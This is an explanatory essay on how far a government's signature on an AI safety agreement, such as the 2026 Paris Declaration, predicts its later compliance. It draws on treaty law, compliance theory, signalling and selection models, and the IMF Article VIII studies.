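# What a state's signature on an AI safety agreement says about its later compliance

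## What signing commits a state to, and why signatories might comply

On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris, alongside nine technology companies. They agreed, among other things, to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable AI models and to share warnings of serious incidents. What should an observer now expect those governments to do?

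Scholars of international relations have long asked what a state's signature indicates about its later compliance with treaties on trade, money, weapons and human rights. Part of the answer is legal, because the duties a signature creates depend on the kind of text, and some texts create none. The rest has to be inferred from how states behave. Where signatories behave better than other states, signing may have changed their behavior, or the states that signed may have been those that were going to behave well anyway.

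### From negotiation to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty in force since January 1980, sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A pact, a protocol or an exchange of letters can qualify.

A state usually joins a treaty in several steps. Negotiators first settle a text and adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of every state involved or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule. States then sign. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign by virtue of their office, but other officials generally need written authorisation. For most large treaties, the government must then seek whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote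 in the legislature, and pass the laws it will need to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the interval between signing and ratifying as time to do this.

Ratification, which follows signature, is the act by which a state tells the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding, normally by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. That is the meaning in international law, though people often use the word for the parliamentary vote. A state that never signed can often accede instead, with the same legal effect.

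Even then, the treaty may not bind anyone yet. It enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly after a certain number of ratifications. If it sets no terms, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. From that date, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. Parties to the same treaty can still have different obligations, because a state may attach a reservation that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself. It may not do so if the treaty forbids the reservation or if the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose.

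If a treaty requires ratification, signing it creates only one duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". Suppose a treaty required its parties to show inspectors the training records of certain AI models. A state that had signed but not ratified would not have to show its records, but it would probably breach Article 18 if it destroyed them, since inspectors would have nothing left to inspect. A state can end this duty simply by making clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did by letter in 2002 for the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

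As an exception, signature alone expresses a state's full consent to be bound, without ratification, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiators agreed on it. An observer therefore has to read the clauses on joining before drawing conclusions from a list of signatories.

### Declarations without legal force

Almost none of this applies to a non-binding declaration, which needs no ratification and creates no Article 18 duty. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, define a non-binding agreement as one that international law does not govern, so the legal rules on compliance and on responsibility for breach do not apply.

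A non-binding agreement is also much easier to make. An American president can conclude one without Congress, and the executive branch claims it can do so on practically any topic. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 such agreements. They found that most of the consequential international agreements of the three administrations up to 2023 were non-binding, while the number of formal treaties that presidents sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Clinton to about five under Obama. They also found a similar shift in many other countries.

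Telling the two kinds of text apart can be hard. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, is working on the problem, and Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, sets out the draft conclusions that it provisionally adopted in 2026. Under these, whether a text is binding depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves legally. An express statement that they did not is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that the word "normally" was included because other clauses may contradict the statement. If the text doesn't state the participants' intention, a reader weighs the remaining indications together. According to the special rapporteur's 2025 report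 to the Commission, one real legal obligation is enough to make a document a treaty. In 1994, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain amounted to a binding agreement.

The Paris text contains no clause on its legal force, ratification or entry into force. Half of its signatories are companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty under the Vienna Convention. These facts strongly suggest that the text is a political declaration, and the nine governments would most likely break no international law by ignoring it. Heads of government signed in person, but this doesn't change the text's legal status, because their signatures bind their states only when they intend them to.

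The declaration still has some value, even though it is non-binding. No world police force enforces binding treaties either. Bradley and colleagues argue that non-binding agreements often work in much the same way as binding ones, because international law relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation. The distinction is also blurred within treaties, which, as Simmons (2010) observes in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, can mix hard clauses about what parties "must" do with soft ones about what they "should" do. Negotiators do give something up when they choose the non-binding form. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists reasons to prefer a binding text, including that it may bring in domestic courts and that it signals commitment.

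### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance means behaviour that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. A country in which nobody trains frontier AI models complies with a limit on training them, though it would have behaved the same way without the limit.

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes compliance from implementation and effectiveness, which people often confuse with it. Implementation is the passing of domestic rules that are supposed to bring about compliance, but a government can pass such rules and not enforce them. Effectiveness is how well an agreement addresses the underlying problem. States may comply fully with a badly designed pollution treaty without making the air much cleaner.

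In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) introduced the idea of an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had taken high compliance rates as a sign that treaties work well with little punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that the rates may be high because states mostly sign shallow treaties, and that deep ones need enforcement. If they are right, a compliance rate means little until one knows the treaty's depth, because 95% compliance with an undemanding treaty can involve less change in behaviour than 50% compliance with a demanding one. A deep treaty can still be ineffective if the large changes it demands do no good.

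Criticism of this kind led some researchers to propose that scholars stop studying compliance. Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Compliance is what a forecaster is trying to predict, and an agreement's depth helps in judging how hard it will be for the state to keep its promise.

Compliance is still hard to measure. A compliance rate needs a denominator, and Simmons notes that nobody knows quite what it should be. For a ban on torture, for example, one would have to count the opportunities a government had to break it in the last year. States also act ambiguously, sometimes on purpose, and some try in good faith and fall short. An observer who wants to test a forecast therefore has to decide beforehand what would count as a failure. Under the Paris text, an observer can do this for the promise to publish evaluation findings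 in a standard format, but it is close to impossible for the promise to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

### How researchers code democracy and autocracy

Many studies of treaties test whether democracies keep their agreements better than autocracies do, using numerical scores for regime type that come mostly from two datasets.

The older measure is Polity, whose coders score each country every year on how it selects its chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that executive, and how openly people can compete for political influence. They give 0 to 10 points for democratic features and subtract 0 to 10 points for autocratic ones, so the final score runs from −10 to +10. Researchers commonly count a state as a democracy at +6 or above, an autocracy at −6 or below, and mixed in between.

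Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts detailed questions. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some experts grading more harshly than others. V-Dem's main indices run from 0 to 1. Its researchers also sort states into four groups: closed autocracies, which hold no real multiparty elections for the top offices; electoral autocracies, whose multiparty elections are not free and fair; electoral democracies; and liberal democracies, which also have courts and legislatures that can check the government. Other datasets divide autocracies by who holds power, such as a party, the army, a royal family or a single leader.

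The choice of dataset hardly matters for some countries, such as Norway, which scores near the top of any of these scales, and Bahrain, which scores near the bottom. Both signed in Paris. The choice matters a good deal for countries in the middle, because moving a cut-off by a point shifts some of them from one group to another. A more serious problem is that an overall score combines elections with courts and legislatures. If high-scoring states comply more, we cannot tell from the score alone whether voters or judges made them do it. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy also includes freedom of expression and association, so if a study uses it to predict compliance with a treaty protecting those freedoms, the predictor and the outcome partly measure the same thing.

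### Screening and constraining

Under a hypothetical agreement, signatories comply 80% of the time, while non-signatories, which have no duty to comply, still behave as it requires 30% of the time. The agreement may not account for all of this 50-percentage-point gap.

That would be selection bias. To find out what the agreement did, one needs a figure that nobody can observe: how often the signatories would have complied without the treaty. Suppose it is 60%. Then the gap splits as follows:

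gap between signatories and non-signatories = effect of joining on those that joined + gap that would have existed anyway

80 − 30 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 30)

50 = 20 + 30

The 20 points are constraining, the part of the signatories' better record that exists because they joined, and the 30 points are screening, the part that reflects which states chose to join. The formula subtracts the unobserved figure once and adds it once, so the two parts add up to the same gap whatever that figure is. Data on who complied can therefore never settle the split by themselves. If the signatories would have complied 78% of the time anyway, the treaty contributed 2 points, and if they would have complied only 30% of the time, it contributed all 50. Screening can even be negative, because states with bad records sometimes join to deflect criticism or obtain aid. If these signatories would have complied only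 20% of the time on their own, joining raised their compliance by 60 points, and the observed gap of 50 understates the treaty's effect.

The treaty may also affect non-signatories, which complicates the split. Simmons points out that governments may absorb a treaty's norms without ratifying it. If our non-signatories would have behaved well only 20% of the time without the treaty, rather than 30%, then the treaty raised their rate by 10 percentage points too, and a comparison between the two groups leaves out that effect.

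A forecaster who wants to know whether a particular state will comply can say 80% for a signatory and 30% for a state that stayed out, without knowing why the figures differ. A treaty designer needs to know how much of that 50-point gap comes from the treaty constraining states, because a treaty that only sorts states by how likely they already were to comply doesn't change their behaviour. The forecaster can ignore the cause of the gap only as long as states keep joining for the same reasons. Suppose diplomats, impressed by the gap, press a group of holdouts into signing. If joining adds 20 points for them too, their compliance rises from 30% to 50%, and a forecast of 80% based on their signatures would be 30 points too high.

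Simmons links screening and constraint to difficulties that arise at different times. Difficulties that come up front, such as a hard fight in the legislature over ratification, tend to screen out governments that plan to cheat, because those governments have little reason to go through them. Penalties that follow a violation tend to constrain. Treaty partners may retaliate or withdraw their own cooperation, other governments may trust the violator less, and voters or courts at home may punish it. Some scholars add that officials who work with a rule for long enough may come to believe in it, which constrains the state even without a penalty.

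Models based on the burdens a government must accept before joining an agreement predict that signatories will comply, but, as Simmons notes, they do not explain why some governments were committed to begin with. They also suggest caution about declarations like the one in Paris. A text that no legislature has to approve requires very little of governments in advance, so signing it should do little to separate those that intend to comply from those that don't. It might still constrain a government if somebody remembers the promise and creates political trouble when the government breaks it.

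### How informative a signature is

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much weak screening matters. Suppose that out of 200 states, 100 will comply and 100 will violate, and that 90% of the future compliers and 80% of the future violators sign. The signatories are then 90 compliers and 80 violators, so the chance that a given signatory will comply is 90 in 170, or 53%, barely above the initial 50%. Refusal is more informative, because the states that stay out are 10 compliers and 20 violators, which lowers the chance for a refuser to 33%.

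If only 20% of the violators sign, the signatories are 90 compliers and 20 violators, and a signature raises the chance of compliance to 82%. The compliers behave as before, so all of the added information comes from the violators' reluctance to sign.

| Future compliers that sign | Future violators that sign | Chance of compliance after signing | Chance of compliance after not signing |
|---|---|---|---|
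| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

For other starting probabilities, odds are easier to work with. The odds of compliance after a state signs equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the share of compliers that sign, divided by the share of violators that sign. In the top row, that ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. If a state with a good record has an 80% chance of complying before it signs, its odds are 4 to 1. Signing raises them to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. When compliers are only slightly more likely to sign than violators, the forecast depends almost entirely on what the observer already knew about the state.

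This calculation helps someone forecasting compliance but not someone designing an agreement, because the "future compliers that sign" include both states that comply only because they signed and states that would have complied regardless. If 50 states sign the invented agreement above and 40 of them comply, while 50 stay out and 15 of those behave well anyway, then 40 of the 55 compliers signed (73%), as did 10 of the 45 violators (22%). Bayes' rule then gives a signatory an 80% chance of complying, and it would give the same 80% if the treaty had constrained nobody.

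The bottom row of the table applies to the Paris list, because only nine governments signed. When few states of either kind sign, a signature can be highly informative, while its absence is hardly informative. Most of the states missing from the list probably never saw the text. The United States is an exception. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting but the country did not sign.

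## Models of which states sign and which then comply

The table of signing rates uses an assumed share of future violators that sign. For a real agreement, that share depends on why states break their promises. A government that plans to cheat can weigh the likely penalty against the advantages of signing, and may decide not to sign. A government that later breaks the rules by accident never made that comparison, so the penalty did not deter it from signing.

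### The managerial view

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that deliberate treaty breaches are rare. Scholars call this position managerial because it holds that parties should manage non-compliance rather than punish it.

In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took as a working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, because they thought nobody could measure how often states comply in general. They gave several reasons to find the assumption plausible. Officials have little time to reconsider every obligation, so they usually follow the existing rule, and an official who wants to break it openly will struggle to persuade colleagues. Governments need not join treaties that go against their interests, and they can shape the text during years of negotiation. Most also accept that they ought to obey treaties.

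Breaches often happen because an agreement's text is ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. It is debatable whether this broke the rule.

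Other states lack the capacity to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to report how much of these chemicals they used. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully met this duty. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Economies also need years to adjust, so a state that is on course to comply can look like a violator if it is assessed too early.

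Chayes and Chayes therefore propose better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They also expect treaties to survive some non-compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They acknowledge that some governments act in bad faith, such as those that join human rights treaties to appease somebody, with little intention of carrying them out. But if they are right about the usual case, a forecaster should spend less time on a government's motives and more on how clear the text is and whether the state has the staff and money to carry it out.

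### Whether high compliance only reflects easy promises

Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was generally good, but argued that this mostly reflects shallow treaties. States choose their treaties, and governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties we can observe are mostly ones that the parties thought they could keep. The article compares the managerial scholars to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals than in one that hasn't, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may just have switched to easier pieces.

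The next premise is that in many policy areas, a state gains by cheating while the others cooperate, even though all of them are worse off if everyone cheats. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As an agreement gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying, so it takes a larger threatened punishment to deter cheating.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs for a set number of periods. Sustaining a 5% cut requires a threat of only two periods of higher tariffs, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5% interest rate.

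If this is right, the weakly enforced treaties that states keep should mostly be shallow, and Downs and colleagues found several that were. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where commitments deepened, as in world trade, enforcement also became stronger. Either party to a dispute could block a ruling under GATT, but rulings at its successor, the World Trade Organization, take effect unless the members unanimously reject them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. The argument predicts such a correlation, but the correlation doesn't show that enforcement caused states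 to comply.

These premises do not show that every deep agreement needs enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that START, a later agreement on strategic arms, cut warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions, though they suspect the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it look deeper than it was. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

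Chayes and Chayes anticipated part of this criticism in 1993. They agreed that states accept looser rules when they doubt that others will comply, but they saw a weak agreement as a possible first step. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. The ozone case is a fair answer to the charge that managerial methods produce only shallow treaties. It is weaker evidence that deep treaties do not need enforcement, because industry may have been ready to give up the chemicals anyway.

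Much of the disagreement is about how many important problems are prisoner's dilemmas. Where states only need to coordinate, as on procedures for emergencies at sea, no state gains by departing from the agreed rule, so good management is enough. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument has little force if most problems are like this, and that nobody can settle the matter directly because governments' preferences are too hard to observe.

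Both camps cite oil tankers. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges of several times the limit were common. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The same reform strengthened both detection and punishment, and the threat of punishment deters only if a breach is likely to be noticed, so the case can't show which mattered more.

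### Sunk costs and tied hands

A government that intends to comply has trouble proving it, because one that doesn't can sign the same text. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending resources now that they will not get back, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking.

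Money that a government has already spent can't affect its later decision, because it is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. Spending it is informative only if governments that mean what they say are more willing to pay. Tying hands changes the later decision, and it may also deter governments that expect to break the promise. In Fearon's formal model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon leaves open the puzzle of why the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't always hold in real cases.

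A signature mostly ties hands, because a government gives up almost nothing when it signs and faces consequences only if it breaks the promise. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, likewise classes public commitments and votes in multilateral bodies on AI as tying hands, and licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on security commitments, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they value flexibility. A vague, non-binding declaration leaves them much of that flexibility, so signing one may tie their hands only loosely.

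Ratification takes further political effort that the government cannot recover. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) point out in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that the government has to assemble a coalition that supports both the policy and locking it in by treaty. The prospect of penalties for later inconsistency also strengthens domestic opposition, which makes joining harder.

### A model with three quantities

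The following illustrative model condenses these arguments. B is the net benefit of signing, which is what a government gains by signing (praise, aid, cooperation from other members) minus any drawbacks of joining, such as a fight over ratification. c is what the state loses by complying, including any advantage it could have gained by cheating. P is the expected penalty for a breach, which is the chance of detection times the loss the state suffers if caught. B and P are the same for every state, while c varies.

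A signatory complies if c is smaller than P. Signing therefore costs a state the smaller of the two amounts, and it signs if that is less than B:

complies after signing if c < P

signs if min(c, P) < B

If the expected penalty for cheating, P, is below the benefit of membership, B, a state can sign, cheat and still come out ahead. Every state therefore signs, and those whose burden of complying, c, is above P cheat, so a signature doesn't help predict compliance. If P is above B, a state that would cheat does better by not signing. Only states with c below B sign, and all of them comply because their c is also below P.

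Suppose that B is 3 and the loss is 10. A detection chance of 20% makes P equal to 2, and a chance of 50% makes it 5. Ten states with different costs then behave as follows:

| Cost of complying (c) | Without an agreement | 20% detection (P = 2) | 50% detection (P = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1 | Behave well | Sign and comply | Sign and comply |
| 0.5, 1.5 | Behave badly | Sign and comply | Sign and comply |
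| 2.5 | Behaves badly | Signs and cheats | Signs and complies |
| 3.5, 4.5, 6, 8, 10 | Behave badly | Sign and cheat | Stay out |

The agreement only screens the two states with c at or below zero, because they would behave well with or without it. At 20% detection, it constrains two others, and the remaining six signatories cheat. At 50%, only five states sign and all of them comply, but the agreement constrains only three.

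Compliance among signatories rises from 40% to 100%, but the number of states that comply rises only from four to five. The rate improves mostly because would-be cheats no longer sign. At 50% detection, the compliance gap between signatories and non-signatories is 100 percentage points. Two of the five signatories (40%) would have complied anyway, and no non-signatory complies, so constraining accounts for 60 points of the gap and screening for 40.

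A sunk cost of signing can keep cheats off the list of signatories without improving any state's behaviour. If detection is again 20% and a ratification fight costs each government 1.2, B falls to 1.8, which is now below P. Only the four states with c below 1.8 sign, and all of them comply. These same four complied before, but now signing predicts compliance perfectly. The sunk cost has this effect only if there is also a penalty, since if P were zero, cheats would sign whenever B was above zero.

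The model can also reproduce the point about shallow treaties. If negotiators weaken the text until every state's cost is 8.5 lower, all ten states sign and comply, even with 20% detection. But nine of them would have behaved the same way with no agreement.

A designer who maximises a treaty's compliance rate can choose the worse treaty. Suppose detection is 50% and larger rewards for members raise B from 3 to 6. All ten states sign, since B now exceeds P, and the three with costs above 5 cheat. The compliance rate falls from 100% to 70%, but the number of states that behave well rises from five to seven.

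### When the cost of complying rises after signing

The models discussed so far assume that each government knows when it signs whether it will cheat. In practice, as Chayes and Chayes acknowledge, a state's incentives may have changed by the time it has to comply.

The state with a cost of 1.5 signs in good faith when detection is 50%. If its cost later rises by 2, to 3.5, it would no longer choose to join, but it still complies because it would lose 5 by breaching. If its cost rises by 4, to 5.5, it defects. In that case, an observer who had correctly judged the government sincere when it signed would have been wrong to expect compliance. At 20% detection, the state would defect after a rise of only 1.

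The rise also changes which states are constrained. If the cost rises to 3 for the state that started at −1, that state no longer wants to behave well for its own reasons and complies only because of the penalty. Simmons and Hopkins similarly argue that even committed governments meet temptations they had not foreseen, and that signatories will then try harder than other states to resist them. Researchers have tried to measure how much harder signatories try in the case of the IMF's currency rules.

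Governments that expect such temptations may prefer weak penalties, which is how Downs and colleagues explain the mild enforcement of trade rules. Leaders know that at some point, perhaps in a recession, an industry will offer them more political support for protection than they would lose among voters. They don't know when this will happen, so they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to permit an occasional breach.

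The model shows why that can be rational. Suppose the state with a cost of 2.5 expects a 50% chance that its cost will rise to 6.5. If P is 5, it expects to bear 2.5 if its cost stays the same and 5 if it rises, an average of 3.75. That is more than B, so the state doesn't sign. If the parties lower P to 3.4, the average falls to 2.95 and the state signs, intending to comply except in a crisis. The agreement then allows for occasional breaches, so a single breach is weak evidence that the government signed in bad faith.

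AI may produce unusually large changes of this kind. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One problem is that the gains from breaking the promise might grow so large that no ordinary penalty would outweigh them, in which case an aggressive government could sign, wait until it had the technology and then renege. Another is that intentions change as leaders are replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. In the model's terms, c could rise steeply after the signature while P stayed low.

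### Where the assumptions fail

States in the model know P, but real governments have to estimate it, and their estimates depend on the treaty. Dai notes that international regimes differ enormously in how they collect information on compliance, with the nuclear non-proliferation regime carrying out both routine and special inspections. Suppose the chance of detection is really 50%, but the state with a cost of 6 believes it is 20%. That state expects a penalty of 2, so it signs and cheats, although an accurate estimate would have kept it out. Even a well-enforced agreement can therefore include states that cheat.

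The loss is uncertain too, because other governments have to impose it. Downs observes that they may disagree about whether a breach occurred. If the agreement provides something that everyone enjoys, such as cleaner air, each member's incentive to punish a violator also shrinks as the membership grows. But he counts many kinds of response as penalties, such as withholding a loan or halting negotiations on an unrelated issue. None of these requires a binding treaty, so P can be above zero even for a nonbinding declaration.

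In the model, each state is also a single actor with a single cost. Chayes and Chayes describe how the State Department drafted the American position for the 1985 ozone convention and then had nine other bodies clear it, including the space agency and the budget office. The agencies that negotiate an agreement may differ from those that have to carry it out. Often the government must also change what companies do. To cut industrial pollution, a state must pass a law, write regulations and make companies follow them, and much the same would be true of a limit on how companies train AI models. A government might face a cost well below P and still fail to comply because its regulator lacked engineers. A larger penalty would do little to fix that, but technical help might.

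Finally, B is the same for every state and doesn't depend on who else joins. Both assumptions may be wrong. Governments may value membership for very different reasons, and in one model of human rights treaties, governments that torture heavily choose to sign. Membership may also be worth more when many others belong, or less if a state can benefit from the agreement without joining. Chayes and Chayes think most states will keep complying when some others cheat, but suspect that a regime could collapse once defections reach a critical mass.

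Suppose instead that detection stays at 50% but B is 3 when five states belong and rises by 0.45 with each further member. The state with a cost of 3.5 would get only 3.45 as the sixth member, so it stays out, and the agreement settles at five members that all comply. But if a summit brought in all ten states at once, B would be 5.25, which is above the expected penalty of 5. No state would then want to leave, and the three with the highest costs would cheat. With the same text and penalties, a signature would therefore guarantee compliance if five states signed, but would not help predict which states comply if all ten did.

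## The IMF's currency rules: how much of compliance the treaty causes

The model of ten states specifies how burdensome compliance is for each state. For real governments, researchers have to infer this from how states behaved before and after joining, and from how similar states behaved outside the agreement. Political scientists have studied this problem in detail for one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international monetary system and lends to countries in payment difficulties.

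### What Article VIII requires

Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, forbids governments to restrict payments for current international transactions. These include imports, interest on foreign loans, business travel and money sent to relatives abroad. If a company owes dollars to a foreign supplier, its government must let it obtain the dollars and pay. Governments may still control capital movements. A government has most reason to break the rule when foreign currency runs short, since it can save dollars quickly by stopping residents from spending them.

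The rule suits the question because states choose when to accept it. A new IMF member can keep its existing restrictions under a transitional clause, Article XIV, which sets no time limit. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) estimated that a member had about a 25% chance of accepting Article VIII within five years of joining the IMF and a 50% chance within 31 years. So for decades researchers could compare states that had accepted the obligation with states that hadn't. The IMF also publishes data on members' restrictions every year, which makes breaches far easier to count than breaches of a ban on torture.

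Political scientists call acceptance "signing", but legally it is closer to ratifying a treaty than to signing one. It binds the state at once, and no member can withdraw it.

Simmons's yearly record counts some lawful restrictions as breaches, because it includes those that the IMF's Executive Board had temporarily approved. By this measure, 38 signatories had no recorded breaches up to 1997, while the Dominican Republic had restrictions in all 31 years from 1967.

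### The first estimate

Simmons argues that accepting Article VIII constrains a government because it commits the government to a clear standard, and the IMF's regular consultations make breaches visible. The IMF seldom punishes breaches, so Simmons expects the penalty to come from investors and traders, who can take their business to a more predictable country.

To test this, she compared signatories with non-signatories, controlling for economic growth, the balance of payments, currency reserves, swings in export and import prices, IMF borrowing and the time since the country last had restrictions. For a country that had only recently lifted its restrictions, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87% without the commitment and 69% with it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The difference peaked at 27 points two years after the last restriction. Among countries that had gone five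 years without restrictions, it was only about 2 points, because hardly any of them reintroduced them, whether or not they had signed.

Simmons also looked at which signatories kept the rule between 1982 and 1995. Democracy made no detectable difference after she accounted for other factors, but moving from a low to a high score for respect for the rule of law (2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale) lowered the chance of restrictions by 45 percentage points. These results separate elections from courts, which an overall democracy score combines. However, the rule-of-law scale came from a firm that rates the safety of investments, so it may partly reflect investors' existing views on how a government would treat their money.

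Simmons acknowledged that states do not accept Article VIII at random, but her estimate adjusts only for differences that she could measure.

### Behaviour that changed before the signature

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%. Non-signatories had them in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. That is a raw gap of 50 points.

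Much of the improvement in compliance came before states signed. Among states that eventually signed Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. After adjusting for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed. Even long before signing, these states also restricted less than states that never signed.

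The IMF's practice explains part of this. Its staff first urged members to remove restrictions, and usually encouraged them to accept Article VIII only after they had done so. The IMF generally did not let a member sign while restrictions were in place. In the earlier model's terms, this works like a sunk cost of joining, because a government has to do the difficult work of removing restrictions before signing.

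The same pattern could also be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign may lift its restrictions early to be sure of keeping its promise. Simmons and Hopkins argue that such preparation should count in the treaty's favour. Von Stein disagrees, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd behaviour for a government building a reputation. This is weak evidence, because if the IMF admits states only when they have few or no restrictions, the rate starts near its minimum and almost any change would be a rise. Her observation that eventual signatories behaved better long before joining is harder to explain as preparation. Settling the matter would require knowing whether these governments would have freed payments without Article VIII.

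### Modelling hidden reasons for signing

Von Stein was mainly concerned with unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. A government with that commitment is more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. In an ordinary comparison of signatories with non-signatories, the effect of that commitment would look like an effect of the treaty.

Her solution was a selection model, a statistical method that estimates who joins and how members behave at the same time. It has three equations:

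a state signs if (measured factors) + u is above zero

a signatory restricts if (measured factors) + e is above zero

a non-signatory restricts if (measured factors) + f is above zero

The terms u, e and f stand for all the unmeasured factors that affect each choice. If u and e are negatively correlated, the unmeasured factors that lead states to sign also make them less likely to restrict.

The model can estimate this relationship without observing the hidden causes. Suppose that, judging by their economies, one country has a 90% chance of signing and another has a 10% chance, and both sign. The second probably had a hidden reason to sign, because its economy doesn't explain the choice. If countries like the second also restrict less than their economies would predict, the hidden reasons for signing probably favour compliance too. To estimate the size of the relationship, the researcher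 must assume that the hidden causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. It also helps to measure a factor that affects signing but has no separate effect on restrictions.

For signatories, the estimated correlation between u and e was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1, and was very unlikely to be due to chance. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which could easily be due to chance. Von Stein then calculated twice how likely an average non-signatory was to impose restrictions, first with the equation for non-signatories and then with the one for signatories, holding everything else fixed. The difference between the two probabilities, which is the estimated effect of the commitment itself, was 13 percentage points in the first year after a state lifted its restrictions and almost nothing from the second year on.

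She concluded that the commitment does little to constrain states and is mainly useful as a screen. Markets can still learn something from a signature, because governments that won't comply rarely make the effort needed to qualify. But she expects the signature to do little to keep a state compliant if the conditions that led it to sign no longer hold.

### Why the estimates differ

Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraining. Von Stein's own estimate of the constraining effect, 13 points, is not trivial.

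They also argued that her estimator is inconsistent, meaning that it would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Because acceptance is permanent, von Stein wanted her equation for signing to ignore the years after a state had signed, so she added a variable that equals one in those years and zero otherwise. Only signatories can have a value of one, so the variable identifies them with certainty, which leaves the standard method with no valid solution. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%.

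This looks like a serious problem for the most important part of the analysis. If the model predicts with certainty that a state will sign, the state's signature gives no information about hidden reasons for signing. The selection model included only 1,288 signatory observations, so its estimates of signatories' hidden reasons must have come almost entirely from the years in which they signed. In those years the IMF's entry condition kept restrictions unusually low.

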